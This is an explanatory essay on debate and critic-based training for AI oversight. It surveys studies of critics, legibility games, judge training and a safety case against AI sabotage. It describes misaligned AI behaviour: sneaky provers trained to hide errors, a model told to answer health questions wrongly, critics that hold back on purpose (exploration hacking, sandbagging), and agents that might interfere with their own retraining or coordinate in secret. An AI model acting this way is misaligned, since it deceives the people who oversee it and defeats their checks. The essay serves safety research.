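*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method that depends on such checks. The policy writes an answer, and the critic names one specific way the answer probably fails, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An external tool tests that claim. If the tool confirms the failure, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0. Both models train on the results.

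A model with 8 billion parameters initially made about 12 false statements per eight-sentence biography. Training with this critic reduced that to 3.0. A rival method that checked every statement reduced it to 3.8 but needed nearly six times as many checks, and training against a reward model left 8.9. *RLAC* also reports that critics trained alongside the policy were more effective than fixed ones, which supports Kenton and colleagues.

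The tool removes persuasion from the debate. It rejects false accusations, however forceful, so a critic gains nothing by making them. The critic also has less to explain, since it only has to state its claim precisely enough to be tested.

But the critic still has to pick a false statement to challenge. If it challenges a true one, the whole biography gets full reward, including any false statement elsewhere in it. Tools are also little help when the policy and the critic misread the question in the same way, because the critic will write a test with the wrong expected result and the program will pass. For many questions that debate is meant for, such as whether a research plan is sensible, no tool can settle the critic's claim.

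### Using several critics

Adding critics helps only as far as they miss different errors. Suppose each critic misses 30% of errors. If three critics miss errors independently, all three will miss only 2.7% (0.3³). But suppose 20% of errors are misreadings that none of them would notice, and each critic independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, but 20.2% of errors get past all three.

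The evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes is a reason to use critics from different developers rather than several copies of the policy. But models trained on similar text may still share many misconceptions. More critics also make more false accusations. If each of three critics independently has a 5% chance of wrongly turning the judge against a correct answer, and one success is enough, the judge will reject a correct answer about 14% of the time.

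### Comparing an answer with an expert's

A critic can find an error more easily if it has a good answer to compare with. In the invented caffeine debate, the policy mistook a standard error for a standard deviation. A critic that also had an expert's review would find two different numbers for the same trial and could look for the error there.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a policy and a critic on pairs of answers to the same question, one written by an expert and the other by the policy. The critic has to say which answer the expert wrote, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks the wrong one. No separate judge decides between the policy and the critic.

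In an earlier version, the critic saw one answer at a time. As the policy's answers approached the quality of the expert's, the critic could do little better than guess, so the policy's rewards became almost random and training became unstable. When the critic sees two answers side by side, it can also declare a tie, which earns each player a fixed reward. If a tie is worth 0.5, a policy that matches the expert reliably gets 0.5 instead of 0 or 1 by chance. Cai and colleagues found that allowing ties was crucial.

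Their method beat the best alternatives that use no answer checker by 13.7% on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2% on a broad set of mathematics problems. On the puzzle, it did almost as well as training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues got poor results from comparisons, but their judge was not trained, and it compared two of the policy's own solutions, neither of which was known to be good.

The critic's task here is to recognise the expert's answer, which may be wrong. A policy might gain by copying the expert's tone and layout, and it has a reason to repeat the expert's mistakes. The method also needs expert answers, but developers use debate partly for questions that experts cannot answer reliably.

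### Training answers to be easy to check

Some errors survive because the answer is so hard to follow that the critic cannot explain the flaw briefly. Training can make answers hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

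One proposed remedy is a prover-verifier game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover has two roles. In its helpful role, it is trained to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role, it is trained to write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains against it, the new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the cycle repeats.

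Let V be how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem. The helpful prover's reward is

+V if the solution is correct, −V if it is wrong, and −1 if V is zero or negative.

The prover therefore loses more reward when a wrong solution is more convincing. In a debate, by contrast, a correct answer and a wrong one earn the same reward if they convince the judge equally well. Penalizing wrong solutions this way requires an answer key.

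Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and correct much more often. But it solved only about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Part of it may come from the flat penalty, since a correct solution that does not convince the verifier gets −1, while a slightly convincing wrong one loses less.

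Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, almost eliminated the tax by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver only for correct answers, then froze it. A translator rewrote its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, without changing the final answers. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions on 56.9%. A single model that they trained in the older way reached only 22.3%, although they note that it had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

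A translator must also keep the solver's answer when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward if the verifier believes that answer, so the game is safe only if the verifier cannot be fooled. In the experiment, Kim and Lee used the answer key to penalise convincing translations of wrong answers. Without a key, a translator could make an error harder to find by smoothing out the clumsy step that would have led a critic to it.

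### Are legible answers more often right, or only more persuasive?

Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover gives some evidence that the same training made correct solutions clearer and deliberate errors harder to spot. In early rounds, the prover's wrong solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with one small flaw, such as an equation that did not match the words of the problem. People caught fewer of these later errors, although the researchers warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

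They also tried a version closer to debate, in which the prover had only one role and earned whatever score the verifier gave it, whether or not its solution was correct. The verifier, which still learned from the answer key, generally became harder to fool. But people were not significantly better at checking the solutions from later rounds (again in a flawed pilot).

Legibility training probably reduces hidden errors when the reward also depends on the truth, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it does when the reward is for convincingness alone. A clear answer does put a mistaken equation on its own line, where a critic can quote it. But critics often miss misreadings of the question, which are the kind of error the sneaky prover learned to write.

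Developers could train a model to write checkable answers on questions with known answers and hope that it also does so on other questions. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Asking for a clear format is not a substitute for this training, as Kenton and colleagues found when they required numbered steps.

### Penalising false accusations

Other proposals try to make the judge's verdict depend less on who argues more forcefully. The researchers who saw critics win with stock accusations suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the policy can show that an objection is baseless. They have not tested the idea, and they do not know whether such patches would make debate robust or only lead to subtler failures.

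Penalizing critics for spurious objections is difficult because the same fallible judge would decide which ones are spurious. In an invented example, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a successful objection, −2 for one the judge rules spurious, and 0 for conceding.

| Objection | Judge accepts it | Judge rules it spurious | Critic's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40% | 30% | −0.20 |
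| True and easy to check | 70% | 5% | +0.60 |
| True and hard to check | 30% | 25% | −0.20 |

The penalty stops the false accusations and keeps the easy objections, but it also teaches the critic to stay silent about subtle errors. A smaller penalty does not solve this, because the critic gives up false accusations only if the penalty is above 1.33 but already gives up subtle true objections at 1.2. The policy would also learn to call every objection spurious. A penalty works well only if the judge can already tell good objections from bad ones, and such a judge needs the penalty less.

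The same researchers propose that both sides write their closing statements at the same time. This would end the critic's advantage of always speaking last, but it would not by itself prevent the back-stab. A critic could still save its accusation for its closing statement, and the policy, writing at the same time, could not reply. To prevent that, the judge would also have to ignore any objection that first appears in a closing statement.

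### Making the critic name a rival answer

A critic that only attacks never has to defend an answer of its own. The 2026 image experiment, in which the players choose which four cells of a picture the judge sees, compared three ways of scoring the debate, two of which require the critic to name one.

| Rule | When the critic names a class | What the advocate tries to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Never | The judge's confidence in the advocate's class |
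| Early rival | Before any cells are shown | That confidence minus the judge's confidence in the critic's class |
| Late rival | After all the cells are shown | The same difference |

Under the early rule, if the advocate correctly names a 7 and no other digit could win, the critic's best move is to name 7 as well. The difference is then zero whatever the players reveal, so neither has a reason to show anything useful. This happened with a judge that saw only the cells. The advocate named the right digit 93.8% of the time, but the judge recognised it only 58.4% of the time, no better than it did from random cells.

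Under the late rule, the critic can reach zero by agreeing with the advocate only if the advocate's class actually wins. Until then, the critic has a reason to reveal parts of the picture that favour another class. The author recommends this rule for debates between language models and argues against forcing the two sides to give different answers, because nobody has a reliable way to decide whether two long answers really differ.

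If a language-model critic had to give a rival answer, it could no longer win just by making a stock complaint, such as calling the solution incomplete, because the judge would have to find the critic's final answer more believable. But the rule would also keep critics from winning when they can see a mistake but can't solve the problem. In the debate about x, y and z, the critic proved that the policy's minimum was impossible but never gave the true one. The rule also doesn't help when the answer is a flawed proof of a true theorem, since both sides agree on the conclusion.

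### Training the judge as well

In the image experiment, the judges were also trained on the evidence that the players chose, using the true labels. When the judge could see the advocate's claim as well as the cells, a single advocate named the right digit 94.4% of the time. The figure was 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates under the three rules, and 88% to 89% in four-turn debates. On the whitened clothing pictures, the single advocate reached 75.5% and the two-turn debates 75.4% to 76.2%. No form of debate had a clear advantage.

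These judges learned mostly to believe the advocate, but to give it a low score when the cells contradicted its claim. That was enough to keep the advocate fairly honest without a critic. Critics had helped in earlier tests because the frozen judge was easy to fool, but they added little once the judge had adapted to selective evidence. The result may not carry over to language, because the players could not make arguments that did part of the judge's thinking. Adding a one-bit signal to each revealed cell barely changed accuracy.

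Training a judge can also go badly wrong. In another version, the judge learned only to classify the advocate's claim as correct or incorrect. Most of the advocates ended up naming the right class about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. The judge's training error kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the judge would have missed the failure. This probably happened because a judge that sees mostly false claims can do well by rejecting everything, and the advocate then gets no more reward for naming the right class than a wrong one.

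Researchers have trained judges for debates in words too. In 2023, Anthropic described a judge trained on questions with known answers while the debaters learned by playing against themselves. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes a judge trained on debates about short stories, which the judge could read only through the debaters' quotations. Both projects had debaters defend a wrong answer half the time. The projects tested how well a judge can choose between two given answers, not which errors a policy would learn when it picks its own answer.

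Training the judge is the most direct remedy when it rejects a critic's correct objection. But this training requires questions with known answers, and the judge learns to resist the kinds of error that those questions produce. A policy could still be rewarded for errors that arise only on harder questions.

### Keeping the policy close to where it started

If developers cannot stop the judge from accepting some errors, they can still limit how strongly training favours those errors, usually with a KL penalty. In the earlier invented example, the best penalty (b near 0.16) brought accuracy to about 89%. A very cautious developer might set b = 1, which keeps unexposed errors near 6% of answers but leaves accuracy at about 73%, because another 21% of answers are errors that the critic could have removed.

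KL divergence measures how much the policy's answers have changed, not whether they have improved. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem 1% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes a divergence of about 3.8. Raising the probability of a persuasive wrong answer to another problem from 5% to 50% takes only about 0.8. A limit strict enough to prevent the second change would also prevent the first, so it would hold the policy back most on the problems where it had the most room to improve. *RLAC* makes the general point that such constraints stabilise training but restrict exploration.

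Kenton and colleagues expect constraints of this kind to scale less well than debate, because in debate the policy's own growing ability helps the judge. The two can be combined, though, and a moderate penalty could give a critic more time to learn about new errors before they become common.

### Stopping early

Developers could stop a run before accuracy falls without losing any capability, if they knew when to stop. The runs with direct judging showed that they cannot tell this from the reward. Kirchner and colleagues had a similar problem with legibility and knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

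Stopping training too early loses capability. In the main debate runs of Kenton and colleagues, stopping 10% of the way through, well before accuracy levelled off, would have given up much of the gain. The best stopping point may also differ between questions in the same run, because a policy can still be learning to solve the easier ones after it has started learning to bluff on the hardest.

### Withholding reward when a debate is inconclusive

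A developer could also ignore debates in which the judge seems unsure. Suppose a debate counts only if at least seven of the judge's eight votes agree, and the votes are independent. If the critic has half exposed an error, so that each vote is equally likely to go either way, the error would earn a favourable verdict only 3.5% of the time, instead of an average reward of 0.5.

The rule also discards many of the difficult correct answers that the policy most needs to learn. If the judge has a 60% chance of accepting such an answer on each vote, about 89% of the debates about it would be inconclusive. Leaving those debates out of training would waste the effort spent on them, and scoring them as zero would push the policy away from the correct answer.

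The rule also misses errors that the critic never notices. The judge has been given no reason to doubt such an answer, and if it accepts the answer with 95% probability on each vote, the answer still earns full reward about 94% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' early debates that allowed draws did no better than direct judging. Ties worked for Cai and colleagues because a tie meant that the policy had matched an answer already known to be good, whereas a draw in an ordinary debate means only that the judge could not decide.

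## How could anyone detect or limit unexposed errors without knowing the right answers?

If a policy's average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during training and its critic wins fewer debates, the policy may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have learned to make mistakes that the critic can't expose. The reward, the win rate and the critic's silence look the same in both cases, as Moya and colleagues proved for the records of automatic checkers. To tell them apart, a developer needs something from outside the training record, such as some known answers, a different critic or human checking.

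### Winning almost every debate with a wrong answer

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, construct a case in which a policy hardly ever loses but is still often wrong. In each round of their model, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the proposer and a responder take turns giving arguments, and a verifier acting as judge rules for "yes" or "no". For every question, only the true answer can win against all possible replies. The debaters know which rules the verifier might be following but not which one it follows. They never see the true answers, so they have to learn from the verdicts.

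In the example, the same question comes up every round, and the proposer can open with either of two arguments. One is conclusive, so the verifier rules for the true answer whatever the responder says. The other is inconclusive, so the verifier rules for whichever answer the responder names. The proposer picks its first answer and argument at random and changes its approach only after a loss. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the responder then names the same answer, the proposer wins and repeats the mistake in every later round. On average it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds, but it loses at most 1.5 debates in total.

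If we judge strategies by their worst-case losses, even a responder that throws away winnable debates is optimal, because in the worst case the proposer always opens with the conclusive argument and every responder loses every round. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided, which they call its regret. They prove that the proposer's mistakes never outnumber the proposer's losses plus the responder's regret. A responder with no regret always names the opposite answer, and the proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

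A critic in reinforcement learning would probably find the better reply by chance and earn reward for it, so the example is not a forecast. But it shows that a developer can take a policy's high win rate as a good sign only if the critic is not losing debates it could have won. Nobody can count those losses directly without knowing which answers are wrong.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest test is to mix in questions whose answers the developer knows and count how many wrong answers the judge accepts. If the policy gives 300 wrong answers to these questions and the judge rejects them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the judge accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers of this kind. But that rate may not hold for the questions debate is meant for, which people and programs can't already answer.

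A test on the wrong questions can be misleading. In an experiment published on LessWrong in September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues first trained a model to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on every subject. They then trained it on debates, instructing it to keep answering health questions wrongly and all others normally. Accuracy recovered well on the other subjects but much more slowly on health, and longer debates slowed it further.

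The judges usually penalised the model's attempts to follow the instruction, so it had not fooled them. Instead, training on other subjects had stopped improving its answers on health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When the researchers raised that share to half, both groups recovered at the same rate. When they removed the instruction, training on the other subjects alone improved the health answers almost as much. A developer who tested this model only on history and physics would have concluded that the training had worked.

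These models were small and their instruction was artificial, and the researchers say they don't fully understand the effect. Still, the effect is a reason to draw test questions from as many subjects as possible, and to be wary of extending the result to subjects that have no answer key.

### Planted errors

Developers can also put mistakes into good answers and measure how many the critic exposes. Saunders and colleagues used planted flaws to test whether critiques helped people. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* also recommends training critics to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about.

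This test can overestimate how many of the policy's real errors the critic exposes, because people choose the planted errors, while training determines which errors the policy keeps making. Suppose nine in ten planted errors are easy to expose and the rest are subtle. If the critic exposes 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the subtle ones, it catches 86% overall. Meanwhile, training removes the easy errors from the policy's own answers until nearly all that remain are subtle. The critic then exposes only about 5% of the policy's real errors but still scores 86% on the test.

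Planting errors also can't cover flaws that no person would think of, even if people would understand them once a critic pointed them out. Developers most need a critic stronger than themselves to find these flaws.

### Old answers and newer critics

Another option is to save answers from early in training and have a later critic attack them. Suppose the original critic persuaded the judge to reject 100 of 1,000 saved answers, and a newer one persuades it to reject those and 80 more. The 80 may include both wrong answers that earned reward at the time and correct answers that the newer critic has learned to attack with spurious critiques. People would have to check the 80 objections, which is much less work than checking 1,000 answers from scratch. If 60 objections hold up, at least 6% of the saved answers contained errors that the first critic failed to expose.

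This gives only a minimum, since both critics may miss the same errors. In the runs by Kenton and colleagues, later critics stopped doing better against the same policy after about a quarter of training. Comparing critics from after that point would probably have revealed little, even though the policy still got about a quarter of the problems wrong.

A newer critic can also be worse than an older one. If the policy has stopped making some mistake, the critic no longer gets any practice at catching it. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a related problem with automatic checkers. They considered tasks with two requirements, such as giving the answer in the right format and getting it right, and a checker that scores only the format. The usual test of such a checker is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random successful answer above a random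 failed one (counting ties as half). Let q be the share of failed answers that have the right format but are wrong. Then

AUC = (1 − q) × A + q × B,

where A compares successes with answers in the wrong format, and B compares them with answers that are only incorrect. A perfect format checker has A = 1 and B = 0.5, because it gives all answers in the right format the same score. When the policy has learned the format, q is close to 1 and the AUC close to 0.5, the same as for a checker that guesses. On grade-school mathematics, a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.519 as the policy improved, although the checker had not changed.

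A developer who saw this fall might retrain the checker on the policy's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with a checker for detecting designs that exceed a device's hardware limits. When they labelled the new answers only by overall success, the checker got worse in all four settings, and a program that used it to choose among 16 designs more often picked one that exceeded the limits. With correct labels for the hardware limits, the checker still got much worse in one setting, because the latest answers contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of old answers prevented this decline.

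Neither experiment involved a debate, and the checkers were small. But the same problem affects any critic tested only on the current policy's answers, because a falling catch rate could mean either that the critic has got worse or that the policy no longer makes the easy errors. Keeping a fixed collection of old wrong answers for testing and training the critic would distinguish between these explanations.

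### Training the critic while the policy stands still

A developer can also stop training the policy and keep training the critic against it. If the critic starts winning with objections that people can confirm, the policy had been earning reward for errors that the critic could expose with more training.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, include this test in a list of early ideas, but they use it to check whether the policy, Alice, might be deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward in training. If further training of the critic, Bob, does not significantly reduce Alice's reward, they count this as evidence that she was not holding back. A possible reason is that an Alice who played below her ability would leave weaknesses for a better Bob to exploit.

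The same result is much weaker evidence that Alice's answers are true. Her reward would also hold steady if Bob could not find her errors, or if the judge kept dismissing his correct objections. A large fall in her reward is ambiguous too, since Bob may only have become better at false accusations.

The test can also fail because the critic learns slowly. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues first taught a critic to trust a fixed model on health questions, using only questions that the critic could answer correctly by itself. This cut the share of health lies it caught from 56% to 8%. They then trained the critic against the same model, which lied in half of its answers. With a judge that always penalised misplaced trust, the catch rate was 58%, 64% and then 74% in the last three measurements, and it was still rising after 6,380 training steps. A critic that had not been taught to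 trust the model had levelled off near 90% long before. The gap was wider with judges that penalised misplaced trust less often. Anyone who had stopped this test early would have underestimated how many lies the critic could learn to catch.

### Critics that stay silent on purpose

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* points out that any test that trains a model on the task in question also assumes the model does not engage in exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. Unlike reward hacking, it is always intentional and usually means giving up reward.

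It works because a critic learns only from the critiques it writes. If the critic detects a flaw but almost never mentions it, training can rarely reinforce the objection, even if the judge would reward it highly.

A critic might also stay silent about an error it could find, explain and convince the judge of, either because it shares a goal with the policy or to keep training from reinforcing its skill at exposing errors. Making the critic more capable would not help in this case.

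Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could keep underperforming despite reinforcement learning. They trained models to underperform on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore their performance. Some models kept underperforming on those tasks while staying capable at others. Other models that monitored their answers could detect this, and training on examples of good answers quickly restored the missing ability. The researchers also found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about their own training, but are less inclined to act on that reasoning. Because the resistant models had been trained to resist, the results show that exploration hacking can work but don't show that critics already do it.

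Good examples are harder to provide when nobody knows the right objection. Redwood Research hopes that training a critic to report one flaw could lead it to report others it had been withholding. This might happen if the critic had wrongly assumed that no person could have noticed the first flaw. In earlier experiments with models that performed badly unless given a password, training on demonstrations usually generalised well. Reinforcement learning was only moderately efficient, which is some evidence against the effect spreading rapidly from one flaw to the next. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* says it is highly uncertain how hard it would be to prevent models from holding back, but judges that careful countermeasures would substantially reduce the risk.

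### A safety case with a limit on errors

None of these tests can show that every error has been found, so developers might instead try to show that few errors remain and that those few can't do much harm. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch a safety case that takes this approach. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system will be safe where its developer plans to use it.

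Their setting is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could earn much more by playing differently.
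2. At any such equilibrium, at most a small share of the agent's answers, ε′, is wrong.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the share of errors below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of at most ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim requires what they call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. They don't yet know how to obtain such guarantees. The second requires a protocol that stops obfuscated arguments, and they suggest prover-estimator debate for this. It also requires human judgements without large systematic errors, because random mistakes by the judges should average out over training but shared biases would not.

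In the comments on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch, a co-author explains how a guarantee would deal with deliberate silence. A debater that ignores a flaw could have earned more reward by pointing it out, so evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more is also evidence against such silence. A critical commenter replies that this moves most of the difficulty into the guarantee. For example, a model might know a secret password that we could easily check. Revealing it would earn reward, but random trial and error would never produce it. A guarantee covering such cases would ensure that the model tells us everything it knows that we could verify, which the commenter considers nearly as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

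### Can learners cope with a few wrong verdicts?

Lechner and colleagues' theory bears on the first two claims, because debaters may be unable to learn an honest winning strategy even when one exists. In one of their examples, debaters who oppose each other can be wrong in half of all rounds, even when each minimises its regret, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore study the cooperative case in most detail.

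They picture every possible course of learning as a tree. Each branch is a choice of answer and arguments, and each node is a verdict followed by the next question. For a set of possible verifiers, they define the debate learning dimension as

max over trees of [ min over paths of ( max over consistent truths of the number of mistakes ) ].

A "consistent truth" is a full set of true answers that fits all the verdicts on the path. The main theorem is that this number equals the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee without making random choices. If this number is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

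This assumes that every verdict follows the verifier's rule. If k verdicts are wrong, then in some cases with dimension d, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When d is 20 and k is 50, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess, the error rate eventually approaches the rate of wrong labels. Real debates may be far from these worst cases, but the result means the second claim can't assume that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time must produce a policy that is wrong about 1% of the time.

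### Continued training and low stakes

To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose holding a debate about every answer and action during deployment and retraining the agent on the verdicts every k steps. If new kinds of question lead the agent to make mistakes that its critic can expose, the next round of training penalises those mistakes. This leaves the agent only the misaligned actions that debate does not catch.

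This is acceptable only if the stakes are low. Buhl and colleagues take their definition from Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, compared with a good one, and k the number of decisions before retraining. The stakes are low if ρ × k is small compared with everything of value that is at risk. Over T decisions, the total loss then grows no faster than

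ρk√T + ρε′T,

leaving out constant factors. The first term covers mistakes that retraining corrects, and the second covers the share ε′ that remains even when training has gone well.

Suppose an agent makes purchasing decisions for a large company. A bad decision costs at most $100, the agent is retrained every 10 decisions, and debate fails to catch errors in 1% of decisions. A new bad habit can cost about $1,000 (10 decisions at $100 each) before retraining starts to correct it.

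| Decisions so far | Mistakes that retraining corrects | Errors that debate does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |
| 100,000,000 | $0.10 | $1 |

Retraining makes the first kind of loss negligible but never reduces the second. After 100 million decisions, the uncaught errors could have cost $100 million, although no single error cost more than $100. The company may accept this if the agent saves it much more. But if a single purchase could bankrupt the company, ρ would be enormous and the same 1% would be intolerable.

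### When the remaining errors share a cause

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judge's verdicts fail, so they treat every remaining error as if a skilled saboteur had chosen it. They then argue that serious sabotage would require some minimum number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent won't commit that many in one run.

A low average error rate doesn't by itself show that few runs contain enough errors for sabotage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The average is one bad action per run. If errors occur independently, only about one run in nine million contains 10 or more. But if all the errors come from one misconception that affects one run in 100 and makes 10% of the actions in that run bad, the average is the same and one run in 100 contains enough for sabotage. From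 the average alone, we can conclude only that this happens in at most one run in ten.

Errors that survive debate are especially likely to share a cause, because critics consistently miss certain kinds of mistake, such as misreadings of the question, and training reinforces whatever habits get an answer past them. A deliberate saboteur would also save its bad actions for the runs that matter most. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre between runs to keep errors from adding up, but they acknowledge that agents based on the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

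Buhl and colleagues' extra check on the final paper has a similar limit. They would train a version of the model as a checker, have it debate the paper several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently had a 50% chance of missing a false result, only about one false paper in 1,000 would pass ten debates. But if the debates always miss a certain kind of falsehood, a paper containing it would pass all ten. They add that the check may also overlook statements that are true but subtly misleading, or small faults that do harm only in combination.

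### What if one mistake is enough?

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument does not work for high-stakes uses, in which a few bad actions could be catastrophic. In those uses, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining after a disaster comes too late. They also consider the argument weak for low-stakes uses with current techniques. In the forum discussion, one of them calls the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch, because the agent might interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to relax the restrictions.

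They still see a use for it, because early, very capable systems might do valuable safety research under tight restrictions that keep the stakes low, and that research could help make later systems safe. They also tentatively suggest ways to extend the argument, such as generating many candidate actions and debating them before the agent carries any out, so that it can choose a good one. This would help if the candidates fail for different reasons, but not if debate favours the same mistake in all of them.

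Another hope is that human judges make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, so most surviving errors would be trivial. This is plausible for accidental errors, since people tend to look harder when a mistake matters more. It is much less reassuring if the agent is looking for serious errors that the judges will miss.
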